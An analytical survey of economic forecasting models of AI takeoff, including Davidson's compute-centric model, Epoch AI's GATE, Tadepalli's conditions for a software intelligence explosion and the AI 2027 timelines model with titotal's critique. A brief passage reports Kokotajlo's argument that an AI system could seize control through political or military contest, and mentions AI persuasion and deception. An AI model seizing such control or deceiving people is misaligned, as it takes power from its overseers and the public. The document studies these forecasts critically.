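| Software research to efficiency | Research return | 1.25 doublings per doubling of total spending | Limits on compute for experiments, secrecy between companies |
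| Start of faster spending | Behavioural | AI can automate 6% of tasks | Demonstrations, forecasts, expected regulation |
| Growth of research budgets | Behavioural | 17% a year for chips, 25% for software | Interest rates, expected profits, subsidies |
| Growth of chip production | Behavioural, within technical limits | 22% a year | Expected demand, export controls, war |
| Share of chips in the largest run | Behavioural, within technical limits | 72% a year, up to about 10% of the world's chips | Caps on training runs, expected payoff |

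The first relation depends on economic and legal conditions as well as technical ones, because Davidson counts a task only if automating it would be profitable with at most a year of adjustment. A law that made hospitals liable for an AI system's mistakes would therefore raise the compute needed to automate 20 percent of tasks, because AI would have to be more reliable before a hospital used it.

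Returns to research can also change without a change in policy. Each doubling of spending on chip research produced 7.1 doublings of operations per dollar between 1970 and 2008, but only 4.3 between 2008 and 2018. Davidson used 5.2, from data on graphics processors, and let the number fall as chips approach physical limits. That is a sensible way to handle a parameter that changes over time, though how fast it will fall is a guess.

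The software figure is based on even less evidence. On an image-recognition test, algorithms became about 52 percent more efficient each year while research spending in computer vision grew by about 20 percent, which gives a return of roughly 2.5. Davidson, following Cotra, halved this because researchers get quick feedback on such a test and would not get it on something nobody has built. The resulting r of 1.25 is above the threshold of 1 for a software intelligence explosion, but a cut of 60 percent instead of 50 would have made it exactly 1. He acknowledged this uncertainty and let the return vary from 0.8 to 5 in the simulations. Like other estimates of r, this one might not hold if compute were capped.

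### Why the spending rule is the most exposed

The technical relations and research returns describe what happens after the money is spent, while the spending rule describes the decision to spend it, which depends on what companies and investors expect to earn. Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its summary that the model does not represent these incentives and relies instead on "hacky assumptions" about investment. In Lucas's terms, Davidson estimated how spending would grow, then used the same estimate for every policy.

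Suppose that just after investors wake up, governments announce a cap on the chips that any company may use for training, to take effect in four years. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build, so a manufacturer that expects lower sales after the cap may decide not to start one. AI companies may rush to finish their largest runs before the deadline. Davidson's model includes neither reaction, and its chip production grows by 22 percent a year until the cap arrives. A modeller who adds the cap in year four would probably get both the stock of chips and AI capabilities wrong for that year. Because the two reactions have opposite effects, the modeller can't tell whether the model is too optimistic or too pessimistic without a theory of what companies expect. Later modellers have tried to supply one by deriving investment from profit-seeking.

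Investors in the model also ignore its forecast. If they believed that AI would go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in three years, many would invest long before it reached 6 percent. Lucas and Sargent had made the same complaint about how the large models treated expected inflation. Davidson recognised that impressive demonstrations might lead investors to act sooner, but a threshold set at a fixed percentage of tasks can't represent a change of opinion.

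The growth rates come from other policy regimes. To estimate how fast chip production could grow, the *Takeoff speeds report* looks at munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew by 20 to 45 percent a year, the recent revenue growth of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and the time it takes to build a factory. Davidson averaged the midpoints of three ranges based on these to get 22 percent. For research budgets he looked at American defence research, which grew by 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research, which grew by 36 percent a year from a small base. He called such figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Wartime governments ordered the munitions and guaranteed payment, whereas a private chipmaker risks being left with an empty factory. The wartime growth rate has little autonomy in Haavelmo's sense, and there is no strong reason to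 expect it from private chipmakers.

Spending enters all three components of effective compute. If software budgets grew by 5 percent a year instead of 25, efficiency would eventually grow by about 6 percent instead of 31. But the growth of spending is not among the seven parameters Davidson found most important for takeoff speed. The top two are the compute requirement and the distance between the thresholds. Human budgets matter less once AI does a quarter or more of the research. Relative to Cotra's method, faster spending brought full automation forward by about two years, and AI's own contribution brought it forward by about six.

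This is a valid defence of an unconditional forecast, but it works less well for policy advice, because Davidson varied spending only within the range he expected if nobody tried to stop it. He also said he had not allowed for an unusually large effort to slow AI down. A cap or a financial crash could push spending far outside that range, and the ranking of parameters might then change considerably.

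### Criticism and replies

Some critics accepted the feedback loop but thought it would run more slowly. One objection concerns λ, the exponent that sets the "stepping on toes" penalty for parallel research. At the model's default of 0.7, doubling the number of researchers increases useful effort by 62 percent. With a λ of 0.1, doubling them would add only 7 percent, and full automation would move from 2040 to 2045 with the other settings at their defaults. Others replied that AI that writes a researcher's code makes that researcher faster without adding anyone to duplicate the work, so the penalty should not fully apply. Changing only the penalty also probably exaggerates the delay, because a harsher penalty needs a higher research return to match the historical data, as the *Takeoff speeds report* notes.

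A more awkward problem is that chip production grows smoothly in the model, which contains no event that could stop it, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Solow's complaint that the large economic models neglected supply also applies here. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and critics estimated that an invasion would set AI back by about 20 months while another company caught up. In an April 2023 survey, experts' estimates of the chance of an attack within a year averaged about 24 percent. No attack came, but the risk continued. Defenders of the model pointed out that the United States was building its own factories, which should reduce dependence on Taiwan after several years.

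Critics also doubted that automation would raise GDP as much as the model implies, which would leave less money for training and research. Davidson's defenders replied that AI's share of GDP can rise even if GDP doesn't. GDP also plays only a minor role in the model for much of takeoff. In the simplified version, AI's effect on GDP doesn't add more to chip spending than the assumed 22 percent growth does until AI has automated about 45 percent of tasks.

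Before Davidson's model appeared, Kokotajlo raised a different problem in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that humanity could lose control of its future before economic growth accelerates, because an AI system might win a political or military contest without being cheap enough to replace most workers. He noted that European empires dominated the world's oceans by 1700, well before the industrial revolution accelerated growth. Davidson largely avoided this problem by measuring takeoff in tasks rather than GDP. He also warned that his framework cannot predict when AI will become good at persuasion or deception.

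Critics' most general doubt was whether anyone can predict technological progress from research spending. They cited evidence against endogenous growth theory, in which a lasting change in policy can permanently raise the growth rate. Davidson replied that his model is semi-endogenous and doesn't imply this. He added that its forecast differs from an extrapolation of past progress only if research budgets grow faster than they have in the past. That is a good reason to prefer the model to a trend line when budgets are about to jump, but it also means that past data can't show whether its forecast for the jump is right.

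Critics who read the code found an odder fault. The program doesn't estimate the compute needed to automate 5 percent of tasks separately, but calculates it from the requirement for all tasks and the gap between that and the requirement for 20 percent. If a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, and leaves the requirement for 20 percent unchanged, the program lowers the requirement for 5 percent by a factor of about 12. Investment then takes off about two and a half years earlier. The user has changed nothing about the easy tasks, so the earlier date comes purely from the formula, a technical assumption that nobody meant to make.

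### The assumptions against later figures

The assumption about total chip production has held up fairly well. TSMC's revenue grew from about $90 billion in 2024 to $122 billion in 2025, a continuous growth rate of 31 percent. Davidson's central figure was 22 percent, and he would have been surprised by anything above 40. Part of the increase reflects higher prices, which his figure excludes.

Sales of AI chips have grown much faster. Nvidia, which sells most of them, reported total revenue of $27 billion for the year to January 2023 and about $216 billion for the year to January 2026, an eightfold increase in three years. In 2022, Davidson cited extrapolations in which the AI chip market grew fifteenfold by 2030. The two companies' figures are compatible because manufacturers can switch capacity from other chips to AI chips, as Davidson had noted. That switch can't continue once AI chips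 take up most of the capacity.

Davidson assumed too slow a pace of software progress. In his model, algorithms doubled in efficiency every two and a half years before the wake-up, although he knew that most measurements gave one to two years. Epoch AI, which wrote the model's code, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. Davidson thought that assuming faster progress would bring full automation forward by two to five years. Later data support his estimate of the return to software research more closely. The averages that Chan and colleagues used in 2026 imply a similar return of about 1.39, though both estimates are uncertain.

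The wake-up rule has done worst. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to January 2024, when by Davidson's estimate AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of tasks. If this growth was the wake-up, it came earlier than his rule predicted. It may not have been, since he expected the wake-up to take AI investment into the trillions of dollars a year. In that case, spending on AI chips can double in a year without a wake-up, and his assumption about the period before it was wrong.

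## AI growth models built on optimising investors and research tasks, 2025 to 2026

Davidson's spending rule is the kind of fixed rule that DSGE modellers had replaced with decisions derived from what people want and expect. In March 2025, Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which makes the same change for AI by having a decision-maker look ahead and choose the best investment plan.

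### How GATE works

*GATE* (2025) sets out the model's three parts in full. The first converts spending into effective compute. The decision-maker can buy chips, or fund research into better chips or better software. Both kinds of research follow a semi-endogenous growth model, and progress slows further as chips and software approach assumed physical limits. Better software immediately makes every installed chip more useful, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards.

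Chips cost more when the buyer is in a hurry, because factories and equipment take time to build. Economists call this extra expense an adjustment cost. Let x be a year's purchases as a fraction of the existing stock. The cost of each chip, relative to its cost when x is tiny, is

[(1 + ax)^χ − 1] ÷ (χax)

Here a sets how soon buying chips quickly becomes expensive, and χ (chi) sets how steeply the cost then rises. With the default values of a = 2 years and χ = 4, a buyer who adds 10 percent to the stock in a year pays 34 percent more than the normal cost per chip. A buyer who adds 50 percent pays 3.75 times the normal cost, and one who doubles the stock pays ten times. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, called the assumptions about adjustment costs "controversial", but thought it valuable to have "a starting point to argue about".

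The second part of Epoch AI's model converts compute into automation. By default, it assumes that a training run of 10^36.5 effective operations could automate every task, a figure based on Cotra's estimates, and that the automated share starts to rise at about 10^30.5. Between those two levels, each tenfold increase automates roughly another sixth of all tasks. In the model, AI can also do harder tasks by using more compute while it works on them, and 100,000 times as much of this compute has about the same effect as 300 times as much training compute.

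AI workers need compute too. Replacing one human worker for a year takes 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The compute available at the start of 2025, about 10^28 operations a year, could run ten trillion AI workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

In the third part, AI and human workers produce output together with ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so the ones that AI can't do limit the gains from automating the others. With unlimited AI labour in half of all tasks and a fixed stock of ordinary capital, output roughly triples if the displaced workers can all move to the other half, and doubles if none of them can. Part of the extra output is then spent on more chips and research, completing the model's feedback loop.

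The decision-maker is a "social planner", an imaginary ruler of the world economy who wants a typical household to be as well off as possible over its whole future. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, and divides compute between training AI and running it. A computer finds the best plan, usually covering 160 simulated years, by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to make the household better off.

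### A planner who knows the future

Unlike Davidson's rule, GATE can handle an announced policy. If a user imposes a cap on training runs from year four, the planner takes it into account from year one and can speed up or hold back investment, which is the kind of response to expected policy that Lucas asked models to include.

A modeller who derives decisions from expectations has to specify what people expect. Epoch assumes that its planner knows exactly how much compute each task requires and knows that AI will eventually do every task. *GATE* uses the word "omniscient". DSGE modellers often make a similar assumption, but the households in their models have usually lived under a tax system or a central bank for years and could plausibly have learned how it behaves, whereas nobody has lived through full automation.

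Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) reports that with default settings the planner immediately invests about 20 percent of world output in AI, well before AI produces much of value. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, more than a hundred times Epoch's estimate of what companies spent on compute in 2024. The figure is so high because the planner is certain that AI will take over the work of the world's workers, who earn around $50 trillion a year, and this justifies enormous spending to make it happen sooner. With the same settings the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider "extremely unlikely".

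Davidson's investors ignored his forecast, whereas GATE's planner believes it completely, and real investors are evidently somewhere in between. Potlogea and Ho list possible reasons why actual investment is lower than the planner's, including future regulation, the cost of robots, and AI companies capturing only some of the benefits of their research. They admit that they can't identify the main reason, but still take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as good evidence that the planner is too confident. The model can't be used to decide between these two explanations, because the planner's certainty is assumed rather than estimated from data.

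Epoch also built three optional additions to make the model less extreme. The first lowers the return the planner expects from research, the second makes the planner unsure how many tasks AI can ever do, and the third stops displaced workers from changing tasks. The first barely alters investment in 2025. Adding the second, with a 50 percent chance that AI never gets beyond 30 percent of tasks, cuts AI investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. With all three, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year near full automation.

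These results are weaker evidence of the model's robustness than they seem. A planner who underestimates the return to research makes one plan at the start and never corrects it, even when research repeatedly turns out better than expected. Lucas and Sargent objected to this kind of persistent error in the large macroeconomic models. When the planner is unsure how far automation can go, the simulation always follows the most optimistic possibility. The planner's doubt can therefore delay full automation, but the simulation never includes a case where that doubt turns out to be right.

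Potlogea and Ho left the additions off by default partly because they worried about "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome". Forecasters who used add factors faced the same temptation. Epoch deserves credit for resisting it, but as a result the model's makers don't believe its default forecast.

Epoch describes the model's outputs as conditional forecasts that do not represent its own view of the future, and advises against reading them as precise quantitative predictions. It recommends using the model to study general patterns, such as how investment tends to come before the benefits. Because a planner makes all the decisions, the model has no markets, so it produces no wages, prices or interest rates for researchers to compare with real ones long before full automation. The model is also hard to run. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes over forty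 parameters, a "clunky" solution method and additions that can make the simulation especially unstable.

### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

GATE treats research as something that money buys, without specifying who does it. Potlogea and Ho note that a software intelligence explosion could occur in GATE only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 percent a year. In his October 2026 paper, Tadepalli instead held chips and human researchers fixed, left out the rest of the economy, and modelled the tasks that make up AI research.

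He started from the research equation given earlier, in which software A grows at a rate proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β and R is research effort. Better software raises R in two ways. The number of AI researchers that the fixed stock of chips can run grows in proportion to A^η (eta), and the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ A^μ (mu).

Each effect sets a ceiling on research effort. Effort can't exceed the total number of researchers, human and AI, and once AI researchers greatly outnumber humans this total grows as A^η. Effort also can't exceed what the human-only tasks allow. If L is the number of human researchers and AI labour is unlimited, the most they can achieve together is

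L ÷ (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.61, this ceiling is about six times L when humans must still do half the tasks and about 370 times L when they must do a tenth. The ceiling rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)) as software improves.

In the long run, research effort grows in line with the lower ceiling. Putting each ceiling into the research equation makes the growth rate of software proportional to either A^(λη−β) or A^(λμ/(1−σ)−β), whichever has the smaller exponent. Progress keeps accelerating only if both exponents are positive. Dividing by β gives the two conditions:

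efficiency returns = λη ÷ β > 1

capability returns = λμ ÷ [(1−σ)β] > 1

If only the first holds, the number of AI researchers grows very large, but research is held up by the tasks that only humans can do. If only the second holds, AI can do more and more kinds of task, but each kind gets less of the same computing power.

As with λ and β earlier, historical data can determine only ratios of these exponents. Tadepalli avoided part of this identification problem by stating his conditions in terms of the two returns, each of which equals one observable growth rate divided by another over a period of steady growth.

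To estimate efficiency returns, he assumed that the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold. These correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07. To estimate capability returns, he used METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and attributed 46 percent of its recent growth to software and the rest to compute. He then estimated how research work is distributed between short and long tasks, with each doubling of the length that AI can handle letting it take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs humans. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45.

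Both figures are uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, and those were the ones that exploded. Only the capability condition held in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. Of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, 85 percent exploded, compared with none of the slowest fifth.

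### How the efficiency estimate depends on judgment

The figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The first, 1.17, comes from the falling price of running AI models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The second and third, 0.99 and 0.92, come from the compute needed to train language and vision models. The fourth is only 0.09. Tadepalli gave the first a weight of one half, because it measures the cost of running AI, and each of the others a sixth. That is a sensible choice, but equal weights would lower efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.92, and the central estimate would then imply no explosion.

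The lowest of the four estimates raises a more serious problem. The study behind it retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations, and found that almost all of the efficiency gain since 2012 came from changes that help more as compute grows. If this is right, much of the historical progress might not continue with physical compute fixed, as it is in Tadepalli's model. The parameter would then change with the situation being modelled, as Lucas warned, although for a technical reason rather than because of anyone's expectations.

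If the denominator includes experiments as well as staff, research inputs have grown at 1.15 a year and efficiency returns fall to 0.80. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, but the staff figures go back to late 2022. Tadepalli calls his data "individually weak" and "somewhat cobbled together".

The capability estimate has more room for error because it is further above 1. Its weakest input is the distribution of long tasks, which Tadepalli fitted to 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest being 18.5 hours. Including tasks of between one and four hours would lower capability returns to about 1.4. The model also assumes that the same pattern continues for tasks that take months. No existing data can test this assumption, which resembles those Sims criticised in large macroeconomic models.

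Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should slow efficiency progress, and calculates that lowering efficiency returns by about 6 percent would be enough at his central estimate. The direction of this advice follows from his model, but the 6 percent figure is of little practical use because the interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. It is also unclear how a government would slow efficiency progress. Tadepalli counts any improvement in quality at the same cost as efficiency, so the rule would have to cover an AI system that writes better code at the same cost.

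### One returns parameter or several

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a single parameter, the r introduced earlier, which must exceed 1 for such an explosion to occur. It assumes that AI already does all the research, so no human-only tasks remain to slow progress. Tadepalli's efficiency returns are the same ratio, measured mainly on the cost of running AI rather than training it.

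Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. The table gives Tadepalli's own estimate and others that he collected.

| What the estimate measures | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running AI on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

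Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and only slightly. The estimates are also less independent than they appear. The first estimate for computer vision comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Davidson and Houlden acknowledge there that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both rely heavily on the same work from 2024.

Adding the second condition does not change the answer much. A modeller who checked only whether efficiency returns exceed 1 would have counted 56 percent of Tadepalli's simulations as explosions, instead of 49 percent. The task model is more useful for the period before AI does all the research, which efficiency returns alone do not describe.

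*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for shortages of human labour, compute and data, and for a wider loop in which economic growth pays for more compute. According to Tadepalli, its method mainly measures reduced-form relations, whereas his derives structural relations from tasks. He says his method requires more assumptions but makes better use of historical data. As in the two-equation economy, a reduced-form measure can help forecast the next year if compute keeps growing as it has, but it can't help work out what would happen if that growth stopped.

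Davidson modelled the wider economy again in a 2026 working paper with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. As Tadepalli describes it, AI is one sector in a network, and advances in one sector help research in others. In a simple case where AI does all the research on both software and chips, and new chips replace old ones immediately, progress accelerates if the returns to software and chip research sum to more than 1. With 0.8 for software and Davidson's 2023 figure of 5.2 for chips, the sum is 6. A software return below 1 therefore rules out an explosion with fixed hardware, but not a slower acceleration in which factories also produce better chips.

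### Where the substitution estimates come from

All the models that divide work into tasks need a value for the elasticity of substitution between them. Davidson used two thirds in 2023, GATE uses 0.61, and Korinek and Donghyun Suh used 0.5 in 2024. All three values draw on estimates of how easily whole economies replace labour with capital, so they are not independent estimates of substitution between tasks. For GATE, Epoch chose a value in the middle of published estimates ranging from 0.45 to 0.87. Tadepalli took the same value from GATE, and he states that no one has estimated the quantity he needs, which is how easily AI research labour can replace human researchers across different research tasks.

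The closest evidence is from Whitfill and Wu, whose two estimates were 2.58 and about zero. But their estimates use the compute that companies spend on training and experiments, while the compute in Tadepalli's model runs AI researchers.

His result is not very sensitive to this parameter, partly because his model leaves out experiments. Even with σ at zero, the least favourable value, capability returns would be about 1.35 and the condition would still hold, unless the distribution of long tasks is also unfavourable. But if researchers can't make progress without more large experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, an explosion with fixed compute is nearly impossible whatever the values of his two ratios. The 49 percent applies only if a shortage of experiments does not limit progress, and he acknowledges that his model does not cover that case.

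### One percent in ten years, or several times normal growth

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 1 percent to American GDP over ten years. He used a standard approximation, in which the productivity gain equals the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving. He estimated that companies could profitably hand AI just under 5 percent of tasks within the decade and cut the cost of each by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent, and the resulting investment brings the GDP gain to about 1 percent.

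In the same year, Korinek and Suh asked what would happen if AI could eventually do every task. Economic growth normally slows when a country accumulates machines, because it has a limited number of workers to use them. If machines can do all the work, this limit disappears and output grows in proportion to the stock of machines. The growth rate is then

share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

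Suppose society invests 40 percent of its output, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and 6.5 percent of capital wears out each year. The economy then grows by 13.5 percent a year for as long as those numbers hold. These figures are illustrative, but the same mechanism produces growth at several times the historical rate in Korinek and Suh's scenarios of full automation.

The two forecasts differ partly because they assume different amounts of automation, but the theories would give different results even for the same amount. If AI took over half of all tasks at Acemoglu's average cost saving, his formula would give a gain of about 7 percent. In GATE, unlimited AI labour in half of all tasks at least doubles output. Acemoglu's approximation is valid only for small changes, so he would not use it this way. But a reader who sees only the two forecasts could easily mistake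 a difference in theory for a difference in evidence.

The results of optimising models also depend on their assumptions about AI. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to a well-known model of climate and the economy that also has an optimising planner. If AI resembles earlier information technology, income per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year in the second half of the century. If it resembles the Industrial Revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100. Under current climate policies, optimal AI investment in 2100 is 3.3 percent of output in the first case and 5.1 percent in the second, compared with 24 percent in 2025 in GATE.

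Economic data from the first half of 2026 do not yet favour any fast scenario. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators for the United States and finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Growth in output and productivity is close to its historical average. Real interest rates, which should rise if people expect explosive growth, are not clearly outside their normal range. The lab counts two indicators as strong evidence, the share of income that goes to capital and the share of software and research in the capital stock. But it compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so an indicator can qualify just by continuing a long upward trend.

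GATE's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 is almost certainly wrong, as Epoch expected. Acemoglu's forecast of an extra 1 percent over ten years is compatible with the data, but so are many others, because about 0.1 percent a year is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. His estimate of the share of tasks affected by AI now looks too low. It relied on what people thought AI could do in 2023, and since then the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown about sevenfold a year. Korinek and Suh's forecast depends on full automation, which has not happened, so today's growth figures are almost no evidence for or against it.

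### Which parameters would survive a change of policy

The table sorts some of the main parameters in GATE and Tadepalli's model by the evidence behind them and by how a government cap on compute would probably affect them.

| Parameter | Evidence | Probable effect of a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which chips fail, about 30% a year | 18,688 graphics processors in one supercomputer | Little |
| Time to build a chip factory, about 2 years | 635 projects, 1990–2020 | Little |
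| Households' willingness to postpone spending | A survey of 2,735 estimates | Little |
| Efficiency progress | Four estimates, from 0.09 to 1.17 | Could go either way |
| Growth of research staff | Recent company headcounts | Could go either way |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Capital and labour in whole economies | Unknown |
| Distribution of long research tasks | 15 tasks, none above 18.5 hours | Little, but poorly measured |
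| Compute needed to automate everything | Comparisons with biology | Little, but far beyond the data |

The first two parameters are mostly technical, and a modeller can reasonably keep them fixed when policy changes. Companies under a cap might use old chips for longer, but this would not change how often the chips break.

The third is the kind of parameter that economists after Lucas hoped would be stable, because it describes what people want. It might not be stable in an economy that grows as fast as GATE's. The survey behind Epoch's figure found that people in richer countries are more willing to postpone spending. The usual measure of this willingness rises by about 0.13 with each doubling of income per person. Epoch's default is equivalent to 0.69, and the model keeps it fixed while the household becomes ten times as rich. If the survey's pattern holds over time, it would rise to about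 1.1.

A cap would change the decisions that efficiency progress and research staffing depend on. A company that could not buy more chips might hire more researchers to get more out of its existing chips, or fewer because they would have too little compute for their experiments. GATE's planner could in principle weigh such choices, but with a certainty that no company has.

Policy probably does not affect the compute needed for full automation, but estimates of that requirement are very uncertain. Epoch's default value is nearly eleven orders of magnitude above the largest training run it lists for the start of 2025, and its range runs from 10^33 to 10^41. A government could use GATE to explore how a forward-looking investor might react to a cap announced several years ahead compared with one that takes effect at once, since building times and adjustment costs strongly influence that reaction.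 It could not learn from the model how many tasks AI would be able to do when the cap took effect.

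## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model, April 2025 to August 2026

GATE and Davidson's model both estimate the compute needed for full automation from comparisons with biology. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, bases its forecasts instead on AI systems' performance on software tasks. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which a leading company automates all its coding in March 2027 and has AI far better than humans at every cognitive task within about a year. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. An appendix contained a model of when AI would automate coding.

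### METR's time horizon

The model extrapolates METR's time horizon measurements. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each AI system that relates its chance of success to the human time. A system's time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the system has a 50 percent chance of completing, not how long the system works. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is about a fifth as long.

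The growth of these horizons is a reduced-form relation, and its rate depends on the choice of tasks. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR introduced a larger task set in January 2026, although the AI systems were largely the same. Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for these errors in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

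A tenfold increase in the human time a task takes also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An AI system that improved at a steady rate would therefore have seemed to improve faster as it passed through the easier range.

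### The model behind AI 2027

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when the first "superhuman coder" would appear. By their definition, a company with such an AI could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition did not require the AI to decide which experiments were worth running.

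Their simpler method starts from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, which they assumed was doubling every 4.5 months. That was a compromise between the 7-month doubling time since 2019 and faster recent trends. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was 1.5 months of work, or 250 hours. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but raised this to 10 years, or 20,000 hours, to allow for the limitations of METR's tests. His 80 percent interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

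They also had to choose a curve. Lifland gave a 45 percent probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, 45 percent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, and 10 percent to growth that slows down. The table shows how many months each curve takes to get from 15 minutes to the two requirements if AI does not speed up research. The last row uses a steeper curve for comparison.

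| Time for each doubling | To 250 hours | To 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 45 | 73 |
| 10 percent less than the last | 29 | 37 |
| 30 percent less than the last | 15 | 15 |

With exponential growth, the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic about the required horizon shifts the forecast by more than two years. With their superexponential curve it shifts the forecast by eight months, and with the steeper one it hardly matters. The shape of the curve is therefore the most important choice in the model, and also the one the data constrain least.

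The simulation then added about four months for making the coder cheap and fast enough, subtracted about one month because companies' internal systems are ahead of their public ones, and sped up progress as AI took over more of the research. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027.

A second method, which Lifland preferred, started with an estimate of when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then added a guessed number of months for each remaining difficulty, such as three for handling large codebases and six for working without feedback. Its median forecast was December 2028.

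### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* went through the equations and code. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, thought the model lacked both a convincing theory and a test against data. The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and later answered in detail in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

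titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first, which is 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity in early 2029 from any starting point. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

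The team reasonably replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. Under the same 10 percent rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take 16 years, and the curve would take more than 160 years to reach infinity. But the published program did not lengthen the first doubling when the starting horizon was lowered. The reply also makes the 10 percent figure even more important, and the first version of the model had treated that figure as certain.

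titotal found little evidence for the number or for that kind of curve. The team withdrew one argument, which was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. If anything, that makes past growth look faster than it was. It also agreed that the recent speedup in METR's data was weak evidence. But it kept two other arguments and concluded that it should have given superexponential growth more than 45 percent.

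One argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards. The other is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Doubling the time horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than doubling it from one minute to two, which requires more specialised knowledge.

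These arguments are fairly convincing about where the curve ends up, but they don't show when it bends. Fithian's results show no clear bend so far, since difficulty rises roughly evenly with each doubling of task length outside the easy range of 2 to 30 minutes. Lifland expects the bend at tasks of weeks to months, which are longer than nearly all the tasks in METR's data at the time.

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it contradicted its authors' own beliefs about the past. In the code, AI made research about 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived. Extended back to 2022, the formula gave about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing research down. This turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speedup minus one, which gives a factor of 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, whereas the code gave 3.06.

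Fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months. Together with other corrections, most suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30 percent. The corrected superexponential curve fits METR's past data much better, but the team admitted this was partly luck, because it had not checked the fit before publishing.

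The write-up of the second method showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the program didn't use it. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead. The team said the curve had informed those dates, but basically agreed that this part of the model had no point and later removed it.

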